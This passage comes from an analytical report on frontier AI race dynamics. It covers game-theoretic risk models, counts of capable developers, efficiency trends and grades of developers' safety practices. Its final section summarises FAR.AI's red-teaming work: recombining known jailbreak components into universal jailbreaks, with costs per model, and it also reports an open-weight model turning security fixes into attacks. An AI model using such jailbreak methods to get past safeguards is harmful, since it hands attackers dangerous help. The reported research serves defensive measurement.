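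At µ = 1 the extra recklessness matters more. At µ = 4, a team with one rival is completely safe if its capability is at least 1.5. The more capable of two teams falls below that threshold 14 percent of the time, and its average risk is then one in three. With four rivals the threshold is 3. The most capable of five teams falls below it 24 percent of the time, but usually not by much, so its average risk in those cases is one in six. Multiplying each team's chance of falling below the threshold by its average risk when it does gives an overall risk of 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. The two risks are equal at a µ of about 3.8, and at µ = 10 the risk is 0.75 percent with two teams and 0.04 percent with five.

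This reversal disappears when capabilities are public, because the leader's care then depends on how far ahead it is, and the runner-up tends to be closer when there are more teams.

### Two competitors as the worst number

Polborn's model gives the opposite answer about the number of developers. In it, all players face the same unknown threshold, and the player with the loosest restraints sets the risk for everybody. If nobody crosses the threshold, the players compete for a prize, and a player with looser restraints has a better chance of winning it.

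Being more restrained than its loosest rival lowers a player's chance of winning without making it any safer. Each player therefore relaxes its restraints until it matches that rival, so all players are equally loose in any stable outcome (one in which no player gains by changing its choice alone). The player that values winning most, relative to surviving, has the strongest reason to loosen its restraints further, so its preferences alone determine which levels of restraint are stable. Persuading the other players to care more about catastrophe would not change those levels.

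Let π be the value this most reckless player puts on the prize, where a catastrophe counts as −1 and losing the competition as 0. A π of 0.5 means it would accept a one-in-three risk of catastrophe if it otherwise won for certain. Let α measure how strongly looser restraints improve a player's chance of winning. For a shared level of looseness, x, below the maximum to be stable with N players, it must satisfy

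(N − 1)/N² × π/(1 + π/N) × α ≤ ε(x).

The left side is the temptation to loosen a little more. On the right, ε(x) is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when the loosest player loosens by another 1 percent. With α = 1 and π = 0.5, the left side works out as follows:

- For N = 2, it is 1/4 × 0.5/1.25 = 0.100.
- For N = 5, it is 4/25 × 0.5/1.1 = 0.073.
- For N = 10, it is 9/100 × 0.5/1.05 = 0.043.

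The risks these numbers imply depend on how quickly danger grows with looseness. In Polborn's example, the probability of catastrophe rises linearly with looseness, and the safest stable outcome carries a risk of 9.1 percent with two developers, 6.8 percent with five and 4.1 percent with ten. A single developer has no one to beat, so its temptation is zero and it takes no risk. Risk therefore rises from zero to 9.1 percent when a second developer enters, then falls as more join.

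Additional developers reduce the risk because a small advantage over nine rivals is less likely to win the prize than the same advantage over one, while a catastrophe, as Polborn points out, is almost equally bad for the developer who causes it no matter how many others die.

The result holds only if π is less than 1. If π were exactly 1, the player would be indifferent between losing safely and a coin toss between victory and catastrophe. Polborn reasonably thinks almost everyone would refuse that bet, but two other assumptions are more doubtful.

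Polborn assumes that the players settle on the safest stable outcome. Complete recklessness is also stable for any number of players, because no player can reduce the risk by holding back alone. Ten companies may find it harder than two to agree on a safer outcome.

The formula also holds π fixed as players join, but the most reckless of ten players is probably more reckless than the worse of two. If each player's π is a random number between 0 and 1, the expected highest value is N/(N + 1). Putting that into the formula with α = 1 gives a risk of 11.1 percent with two players, 11.8 percent with three, 11.1 percent with four and 10.3 percent with five. The risk is now highest with three players, and a group needs at least five to be safer than a pair.

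### Whose carelessness hurts whom

Polborn's model differs from the race model of Armstrong and colleagues mainly in when a careless developer endangers itself. In the race model, it does so only if it wins, so each new rival reduces the danger it faces from its own carelessness. In Polborn's model, the least careful developer risks everyone's survival, including its own, whether or not it would have won.

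Even on Polborn's account, more competitors lower the risk only if they share a threshold. Suppose instead that each player's system has its own unknown threshold, independent of the others, and the rest of the example stays the same. Identical players still face the same balance between temptation and danger, so each runs the same risk as before: 9.1 percent in a pair and 4.1 percent in a group of ten. But although each player is more careful in a larger group, the combined risk rises from 17.4 percent with two players to 29.6 percent with five and 34.3 percent with ten.

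Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds something similar in a more detailed model. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable, knowing that faster progress leaves less time for safety research. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that if three labs were racing, each would use half its computing power this way and the risk of catastrophe would be 75 percent, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With two labs, each uses 11 percent and the risk is 53 percent. With four or five, each uses the maximum of 95 percent and the risk is 81 percent.

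For these figures, Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same however many labs share it. A lab in a group of five therefore causes only a fifth of the danger, so it has little reason to slow down. Gan also tries the alternative, in which each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. Competitive pressure then peaks at three labs and weakens beyond that, as it does in Polborn's model, so labs may slow down as more join. The total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five. This is a numerical result for one set of assumptions, and Gan doesn't claim that it holds in general.

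Polborn has since co-written a model with the opposite result from his earlier one. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off for reaching AGI. In the earlier model safety took no resources, so adding firms could not shift resources from safety to speed.

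Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that a race between two rival states becomes more dangerous the more the loser's safety counts. They let overall safety be a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's, as it might be if both carry out dangerous tests along the way. A state that takes care and then loses has mostly protected its rival's success, which it values less than its own. Giving the two states equal weight raises the risk from 50 to 75 percent if neither state knows its capability, enmity and µ are both 1, and the higher score always wins. An average differs from Polborn's rule because a careful rival partly makes up for a careless one, so neither bears the full consequences of its own carelessness.

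### What rivals know and how much a lead is worth

According to Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. That may be bad news for openness, since publishing test results would show every team how close its rivals are. But in their model the highest score wins for certain, however small the lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a chance of winning that depends on the size of the lead. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state i beats state j with probability

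e^(m·kᵢ) / [e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)],

where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the winner is random. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the result approaches the rule used by Armstrong and colleagues.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner raises the chance of victory by more. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for developers to know each other's capabilities. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, public information is riskier than private information when decisiveness (m) is above 6 and safer when it is below. Learning a rival's capability can show that the race is close, which tempts both sides to cut corners, or that one side is far ahead, which reduces the temptation for both. The first effect outweighs the second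 only when small leads are decisive.

A rival's capability may matter even more if developers can respond to it over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment. If AI advances beyond what safety research can handle, both face a growing risk of a disaster that ends their profits. When this risk is high enough, mutual restraint can be in both firms' interest even without government enforcement. At low risk they race, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if each firm can hide new capabilities until it deploys them, because a firm that stops cooperating can build up a lead before its rival notices. Openness doesn't have this benefit in a race where everyone chooses a safety level only once, because there is no ongoing cooperation to sustain.

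Gan considers a more radical kind of openness, in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No lab can then get ahead, so all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together, which cuts the risk in the model from 75 to 6 percent. If labs delayed publication or kept some research private, they would still race to some extent. The model also covers only loss of control, so it omits the risk that people might misuse what the labs publish.

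Whether one more developer makes the others reckless may also depend on how close it is to the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a state that is behind usually won't use a risky technology until it catches up, if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or has little chance of winning. If the two are bitter enemies and the gap is small, the state that is behind will cut corners, and the danger can fall when it catches up. On this account, a weak newcomer might change very little, while a hostile one just behind the leader could be more dangerous than one level with the leader.

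Mistakenly believing that one is behind can have the same effect as being behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

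Competition can also make firms wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms rush to deploy AI when being first brings a large advantage, but may wait when they can learn from a rival's experiments instead of running their own. The rush is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar, which is worrying because the leading AI developers' methods have much in common.

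Experiments on these questions are rare. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a two-player race in which unsafe choices brought faster progress but also built up a risk to the player who made them. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices, which fits the idea that a developer close behind the leader is dangerous. But each player's unsafe choices put only that player at risk, so the experiment can't show whether people would hold back to avoid a disaster that hits everyone. It also can't show what adding a third player would change.

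## How many organisations can build the most capable AI, and how fast is that changing?

In the models above, the risk can depend heavily on whether there are two developers or ten. In practice, the number depends on how capable an organisation must be to count as a developer. In mid-2026, about four companies were at the frontier, and at least nine had built a system roughly as good as the best one from a year earlier. At least thousands of organisations could download a strong open-weight model and modify it. The number at the frontier is growing slowly, if at all, while the number that can reach any fixed level of capability is growing fast.

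### Counting at three levels

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines models' results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gap of seven points represents about six months of progress.

Four developers were at the frontier in late May 2026, if that means having a model within five points of the best on Epoch's scores, which is roughly four months of progress. Nine developers, including those four, were within a year of the frontier, meaning a gap of at most 14 points from the best model.

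| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 8 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 8 |
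| xAI | US | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 10 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 11 |

The count of nine developers is a minimum, because Epoch scores only models with enough public test results. xAI and DeepSeek have also released newer models than the ones in the table. The order of the top four means little, since each score has a margin of error of several points. If the comparison is with the best model of May 2025 (OpenAI's o3, with 147.3 points) instead of the average trend, the count falls only to eight, because DeepSeek's model scores less than a point below o3.

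The ranking also changes from month to month. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed six labs with a model above 50 points on its own index. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 came within three points of the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. So the frontier has between four and six developers, depending on the index and the month. Until recently, it was entirely American. According to Epoch AI, US developers built every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025, while Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

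We can also count the developers whose models took more than a given amount of computation to train. Researchers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a chip performs. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models above this threshold, from twelve developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had built 19 of the 33.

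This list is a poor guide to who can build dangerous AI. It includes the Saudi oil company Aramco but not DeepSeek or Moonshot. DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a fifth of what GPT-4 took in 2023, but it scores 20 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index.

Compute thresholds are more useful for showing how quickly the number of models above a fixed level grows. Epoch AI reports that developers trained only two models with more than 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts at least 324 by May 2025. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and over 200 by the start of 2030. For the EU's lower threshold, GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.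 The number of developers is smaller, since each usually builds several models. At the ratio of models to developers in the 2025 list, 30 models would mean about eleven developers.

The number of models near the frontier grows much more slowly. Epoch AI also counts how many models each year use more than a tenth of the computation of the largest training run. The historical median is 3, and continuing the trend gives 11 in 2030. Epoch's more extreme scenarios give 3 and 56, so the trend is weak evidence of what the number will be. Still, an organisation that could never afford to join the leaders may well be able to match what they did a few years earlier.

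The largest group is the organisations that can download, run and retrain a leading open-weight model. Nobody has counted them. The biggest open models need a server with several expensive chips, but cloud companies rent out such servers by the hour. Smaller models fit on the graphics card of a gaming computer, and Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, reports that the best of these match the frontier within a year. The group therefore includes most university computer science departments, many software companies and many hobbyists.

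What this group can do depends mostly on the best model it can download. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

### What keeps newcomers out

A newcomer to the frontier must pay for much more than one training run. OpenAI used most of its computation in 2024 for experiments. The much smaller Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho. A developer that copied a leader's final recipe exactly could skip much of this experimentation, but leaders rarely publish the whole recipe.

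AI chips are expensive, and a few companies own most of them. In 2025, when companies were building clusters that cost around $10 billion each, Epoch AI's median projection was that the largest would cost $200 billion by 2030. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that five large cloud companies own over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. US export controls restrict what Chinese developers can buy, but Epoch estimates that smugglers brought computing power equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total.

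Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's essay concludes that smaller companies probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computation by being cleverer. Frontier companies can hire clever people too. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and have more chips to test their ideas on.

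Electricity is a smaller obstacle, more likely to delay a rich newcomer than to stop one. The largest training runs will need several gigawatts by 2030, roughly the output of several large nuclear reactors, but companies can build a gigawatt data centre in two years or less.

The supply of chips may increasingly limit the number of frontier developers. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2025 it projected that the computation used in the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year. If both trends held, a frontier run would use nearly twice as large a share of the new chips each year, and the world could support fewer such runs at once. Some of the 4.6-fold growth comes from training for longer, which takes no extra chips, so that share would grow more slowly than these figures suggest.

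### How efficiency lowers the price

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computation for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. The claimed cost therefore fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, although part of the fall came from better chips, and Mosaic was advertising a product.

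Estimates of the yearly gain from better algorithms include about 3x, about 6x, and 16 to 60x. They differ partly because researchers can define "the same capability" differently. Benchmark scores include the gains from post-training, but measures of how well a model predicts ordinary text miss much of them. The estimates also depend on which developers' models are compared. Comparing an inefficient leading model with the most efficient later model to match it gives a much higher estimate, especially if the later model was trained on the leading model's outputs.

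Epoch's own scores give very different rates of efficiency gain depending on which models are compared. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, beat the original GPT-4 with about a sixth of the computation. The two came out 21 months apart, so the gain was at least 2.8x a year. Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and beat it with 1/86 of the computation, which would be a gain of more than 3,000x a year. That figure is not credible, because Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size and Epoch labels its estimate of Grok 4's computation "speculative".

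As an illustration, suppose a training run costs $500 million today and only algorithmic efficiency changes. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches $1 million after

t = ln(500)/ln(r) years.

That is 5.7 years at 3x, 3.5 years at 6x and 1.5 years at 60x. At the slowest rate, a government would have almost six years to prepare for small companies being able to train such a model from scratch, but at the fastest it might not have time to pass a law.

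The calculation leaves out the experiments, the data and the people who know how to keep a large training run from failing, all of which a small company with $1 million would still need. It also leaves out the cost of running the finished model, which can be low for one user but not for someone who wants thousands of copies working around the clock. The rate may not last either, since nobody knows how many large savings remain to be found. Cheaper chips, on the other hand, would bring the date forward.

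Cheaper training doesn't necessarily shrink the leaders' advantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency. More developers can reach a given capability, and every developer, including the leaders, can get more from the same budget. The developers that spend most therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

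Suppose a dangerous capability takes $3 billion of computation with today's methods, and methods become three times as efficient each year. A leader that spends $1 billion on a training run can reach it in one year. A follower that spends $100 million needs methods 30 times as efficient as today's, which takes 3.1 years. For about two years, only the leader can build the dangerous system, and after that both can. By then the leader's $1 billion buys computation that would cost $30 billion with today's methods, still ten times as much as the follower's.

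The leaders may gain even more than this example suggests. According to Epoch AI's essay, some innovations, such as the transformer (the design behind modern language models), save proportionally more computation in larger training runs. A follower with a tenth of the computation would benefit less from them.

Bernardi and colleagues conclude that rules for every model above a fixed level of capability would eventually cover huge numbers of small developers, perhaps even individual citizens. Rules that apply only to the most capable models of the day would remain easier to enforce, but they would stop covering a dangerous model once more capable ones existed.

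### Copying and theft

A follower can also save money by letting others do the research. It can hire people from leading companies, read what they publish, or learn from their products that something is possible. Epoch AI notes, for example, that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, sometimes using several times less training computation. But leaders can copy others too, and open-weight models are particularly easy to learn from.

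Training on a rival's outputs probably favours followers more. In this method, usually called distillation, a developer sends a frontier model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) this way, while about 4 billion can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model.

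A distilled model is less capable than the model it learns from, and smaller distilled models lose more ability. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems with 37 billion active parameters (the ones it uses at each step). A distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 percent. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the computation a follower needs by a factor of several, but less than ten. A follower probably still has to do some large-scale training by trial and error, and it can't distil a model that the leader keeps to itself.

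An organisation can avoid that last obstacle by stealing a model's weights. There has already been at least one prominent leak. In 2023 Meta made its Llama model available to researchers on request, and a week later anyone could download it from the internet.

How many organisations gain access to a stolen frontier model depends on whether the thief shares it. A government that steals a model and keeps it secret adds one organisation to those at the frontier, and it soon falls behind again unless it can improve the model itself or steal the next one. If the thief posts the weights online, everyone who can run an open-weight model gains access.

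### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier in the first five months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. To allow for measurement error, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counted the open model as having caught up with the earlier leader if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations.

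That test is generous to open models, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's. The average gap in score was 8 points, which would take almost seven months to close at 14 points a year. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Both figures probably understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions aren't public and leading companies sometimes hold back their best systems.

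*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal web page, gives a lower estimate, putting Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind closed models. It compares GLM-5.2's release date with that of the first closed model to score at least as high on Artificial Analysis's index. The page also reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model scored 60. A model can therefore be only a few months behind by this measure and still score well below the current best.

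In cyberattacks, open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed models, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on breaking into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

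The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that the same institute measured for most of 2025. But its comparison doesn't show that open models will keep pace with the latest advances. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen, and no open model it tested had matched them. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyberattacks when it came out, but "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

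Figures from the autumn of 2026 are at the upper end of these ranges. In September Epoch AI put open models about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test with questions about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. In October it found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on its index of cyber skills. The lag may have grown since the spring, or the figures may be higher because the tests are different.

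These lags are shorter than we would expect if followers had a tenth of the leader's computation. Suppose such a follower's training computation grows 4.6-fold a year, like the leader's, and its efficiency improves threefold a year. Its effective computation then grows 13.8-fold a year, and it needs 10.5 months to reach the leader's present level. If efficiency improves sixfold a year instead, it needs about eight months. If distillation and other copying cut the effective disadvantage from tenfold to threefold, the lag would be five months with threefold efficiency gains and four months with sixfold gains, close to what Epoch measured in the spring.

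This calculation is rough, and some of the difference could come from open models doing better on public tests than in real use. But if copying is the main explanation, leaders could add several months to the lag by keeping their best models private, though they would lose the revenue from selling access to them.

### AI that does AI research

AI systems increasingly help build their successors. This could widen the leading developers' advantage, because they have the best systems first and can run more copies of them. According to Epoch AI's essay, the present gains are "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though they are likely to grow in the next few years. The gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in computing power didn't.

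AI that can do the work of AI experts could also spread the ability to build the most capable systems, as Barnett and Scher fear. A government or an oil company with plenty of chips but few experts would no longer have to persuade experts to move there. If such an AI were released with open weights six months after the leaders had it, every organisation with enough chips could use it.

Whether automated research widens or narrows the leaders' advantage depends largely on whether chips or researchers are scarcer. It would make skilled labour cheaper for everyone, but experiments would still need chips, and the leaders own far more of them. The leaders would therefore probably pull further ahead at the frontier. Their discoveries would also make today's capabilities cheaper, so more developers could build AI at any given level of danger.

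Faster progress would also turn the same time lag into a larger capability gap. At 14 points a year, a developer six months behind the leader trails by seven points, a little less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If automated research doubled the pace, a six-month lag would mean a gap of 14 points.

How far the new methods spread will depend partly on how well the leaders keep them secret. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

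## How careful are developers, and how far apart are they?

Outsiders can't see most of what an AI company spends on safety or gives up for it, so they have to judge its care from the policies it publishes and how its models behave in tests. Anthropic ranks near the top and xAI near the bottom on both kinds of evidence, but some companies in between look careful on one and careless on the other. The gap is wide, at least for misuse. In one comparison, breaking the weakest model's safeguards cost less than a hundredth of what breaking the strongest models' would. Yet even the most careful developer would fall well short of what regulators demand of airliners and nuclear reactors.

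### Grading the companies

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The first index, published in November 2024, covered six companies. The July 2026 edition covers nine and uses 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release and how well it protects whistleblowers. The institute collected public documents up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven experts in AI research and governance then graded each company in six domains, choosing for themselves how to weight the indicators. The overall score is the average of their assessments on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

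The table gives results overall and for three of the six domains. Risk assessment covers testing for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders. Current harms includes benchmark results, privacy and serious incidents. Existential safety covers plans and research for keeping control of much more advanced AI.

| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
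|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | none | F | F | F |

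The three leaders are well ahead of Meta, and Meta is well ahead of the rest. Small differences in score mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, so it would have kept its December grade if one of the seven reviewers had marked it a third of a grade higher throughout. Nobody outside the panel can tell how much the reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

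One company's grade rose between December and July and four fell, but those four didn't necessarily become less careful. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the December edition and added two, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military uses of their AI. Both count towards the current harms grade, so a company could lose points without behaving any worse. Reviewers may also expect more precautions as models become more capable. The July edition was still the latest on the institute's home page in early December 2026.

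### What the grades leave out

The grades measure policies and procedures more than danger. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and another four concern the company's safety framework, the document in which it sets out which capabilities it would consider dangerous and how it would respond to them. None is an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's, which doesn't mean Mistral is eight times as dangerous, especially since Mistral wasn't among the nine developers within a year of the frontier in Epoch AI's scores for May.

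The index is also a poor measure of what a company gives up for safety. A company that spent heavily on security without disclosing it would score badly, while one that published an impressive framework might score well until somebody noticed that it had ignored the framework at its next launch. The reviewers are aware of the problem, and concluded that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, the leaders' reassuring statements didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation.

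The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. This may be partly because careful companies have more to report. But answering the survey is also one of the indicators, and the answers can tell reviewers about precautions they would otherwise miss.

A company that considers catastrophe far-fetched will also score badly. The Future of Life Institute faults Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI and for describing no strategy to control it. Someone who shares the leaders' view could dismiss Mistral's F for existential safety as a difference of opinion, but not its F for current harms or its weak results on ordinary safety benchmarks.

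The institute says the three Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, not independent leadership on safety. Whether a developer took a precaution voluntarily doesn't affect how risky its system is today, but it helps predict what the developer would do about a danger the rules don't yet cover. On such dangers, the institute describes the three companies' deference to government guidance as "complete passivity". Regulation explains only some of the differences between developers. DeepSeek scored about half as high as Z.ai under the same government, and Mistral came last although the European Union regulates AI safety more than most places do.

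The institute also has its own agenda. It runs public campaigns about AI, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement, a call for a ban on superintelligence that the institute organised. Some reviewers are campaigners too. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a youth-led group that advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger, whom the institute quotes on its results page, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". A severe panel lowers every company's grade, so this casts more doubt on whether Anthropic's grade should be as low as a C+ than on whether it should be higher than xAI's.

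A more serious limitation for the argument about careless developers is that the index covers only nine well-known companies. It leaves out Moonshot, which had the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's scale in May 2026, as well as MiniMax and anyone who modifies an open-weight model. The least careful developer in the world is probably not among the nine, so the real spread is likely wider than the table shows.

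### Promises and disclosure

Another way to judge companies is by whether they keep their promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, seven of the nine companies in the index (all but Alibaba and DeepSeek) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. By mid-2026, five of the seven had published fairly full frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, Z.ai had published none, and Mistral had not yet published a full one.

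Five of the seven developers have published a policy, but publishing one is easier than following it. Four of the five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger levels. At xAI, the institute found no procedure linking the crossing of a danger threshold to a decision about release, so the company can comply with its written policy without changing anything it does.

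Companies also differ greatly in what they disclose. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives companies up to 100 points for publishing information about their main models, such as the training data and what happens after release. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that in the 2025 edition IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

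That fall exaggerates the change, because the researchers added new indicators and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The scores also cover openness of every kind, so IBM's 95 is weak evidence that IBM is unusually careful about catastrophic risks. DeepSeek and Meta both scored low even though they had released models for anyone to download, so a developer that shares its weights isn't necessarily open about anything else.

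Firms that build products on top of other companies' models often disclose even less. Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge and colleagues examined 30 AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026), 25 of the 30 had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information about testing by third parties. Some of these firms may test their agents and keep the results private. But Staufer points out that an agent's tools, memory and planning also affect its safety, so OpenAI's or Google's tests of the underlying model can't replace tests of the finished agent.

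### Testing safeguards directly

Attacking a model's safeguards shows how well they work, whatever the developer has written about them. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking the safeguards of four leading models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Its researchers divided known jailbreaks into their basic components, wrote software to recombine them and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as reusable attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

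Researchers spent $58 to find a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5, meaning an attack that worked in every domain they tested, and $24 to find one that worked only for cyberattacks. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimated that finding one with their software would cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times as much as for Grok.

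These prices assume an attacker who has the software but makes little effort. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Someone without the software would have to build something similar or copy attacks from public forums, where the researchers found some of the components that worked.

A 240-fold difference in price can produce a much smaller difference in risk. If one in ten of the people willing to spend $58 on a jailbreak were also willing to spend $14,000, the weaker safeguards would let through ten times as many attackers as the stronger ones. If attackers try other models when one refuses, as FAR.AI expects, this is a weakest-link case and only Grok's price matters.

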